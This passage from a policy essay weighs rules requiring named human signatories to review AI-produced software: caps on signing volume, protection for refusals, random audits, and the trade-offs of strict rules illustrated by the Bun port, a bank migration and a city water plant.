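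A cap on how much one person may sign would most directly address the problem of bank employees and insurance doctors approving thousands of documents unread. If the senior engineer above could sign only what she could read in 40 hours a month, she could cover about six developers instead of eight. The firm would then have to hire another senior engineer or produce less. A cap in lines of code would be crude, because renaming something can change 2,000 lines harmlessly, while an error in a single line can open the wrong valve. A regulator could set the cap in hours instead, but would have to trust people's timesheets.

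A signatory must be able to refuse without being punished, and her refusal must be hard for the firm to ignore. The law could forbid firms from dismissing someone for refusing, but a firm might still look for a replacement who is more willing to sign. American listed companies must already disclose when they change auditors and report certain disagreements with the old ones. A similar rule could require a firm to tell the next signatory and the regulator why the last one refused. Some refusals will be mistaken or overcautious, though, and will delay useful systems until someone settles the dispute.

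Random audits would support all of these requirements. In the earlier example, auditing one signature in ten made it worthwhile to study the system. Audits need the same scarce experts, and companies would have to show the auditors confidential designs. Audits also work best soon after signing, before the signatory has a reason to reconstruct what she should have known.

### What a strict rule would block

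A rule that demanded full understanding would have left users with worse software. If Sumner had needed to read every line, he would probably not have started the port. He writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its crashes one at a time. The new version fixes 128 bugs that users of the last Zig version can still reproduce, while the port introduced 19. After repeating a task 2,000 times in one test, the old version used more than 6,700 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

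That is a strong argument against applying one strict rule to everything, but it is weaker where a failure is hard to undo. Someone with a broken copy of Bun can go back to the previous version, but TSB could not realistically return its customers to Lloyds' computers, and a city cannot recall water that people have drunk. A regulator could therefore demand much more understanding of systems that can cause lasting harm or that have no fallback. Firms would argue over which systems belong in that group, and some would describe a dangerous system as only an aid to human decisions.

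A strict rule could also move work elsewhere. A developer who cannot answer LLVM reviewers' questions can keep the change in a private copy, and a company can run its AI from a country that requires no signature. Lawmakers can limit this by applying the rule where a system is used instead of where it was built. The city might then be unable to buy the best control software if its foreign maker refuses to let an engineer examine it.

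Pressure to relax the rule would grow as AI improved. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), an untested framework that gives every AI output a named human owner, points out that the effort of overseeing AI becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more capable. Checking the output also takes the time of the skilled people whose workload the firm hoped to reduce. If the water plant's software has run for three years without failing, the engineer who asks the city for another $60,000 to study the latest version will have to explain what the previous spending achieved.
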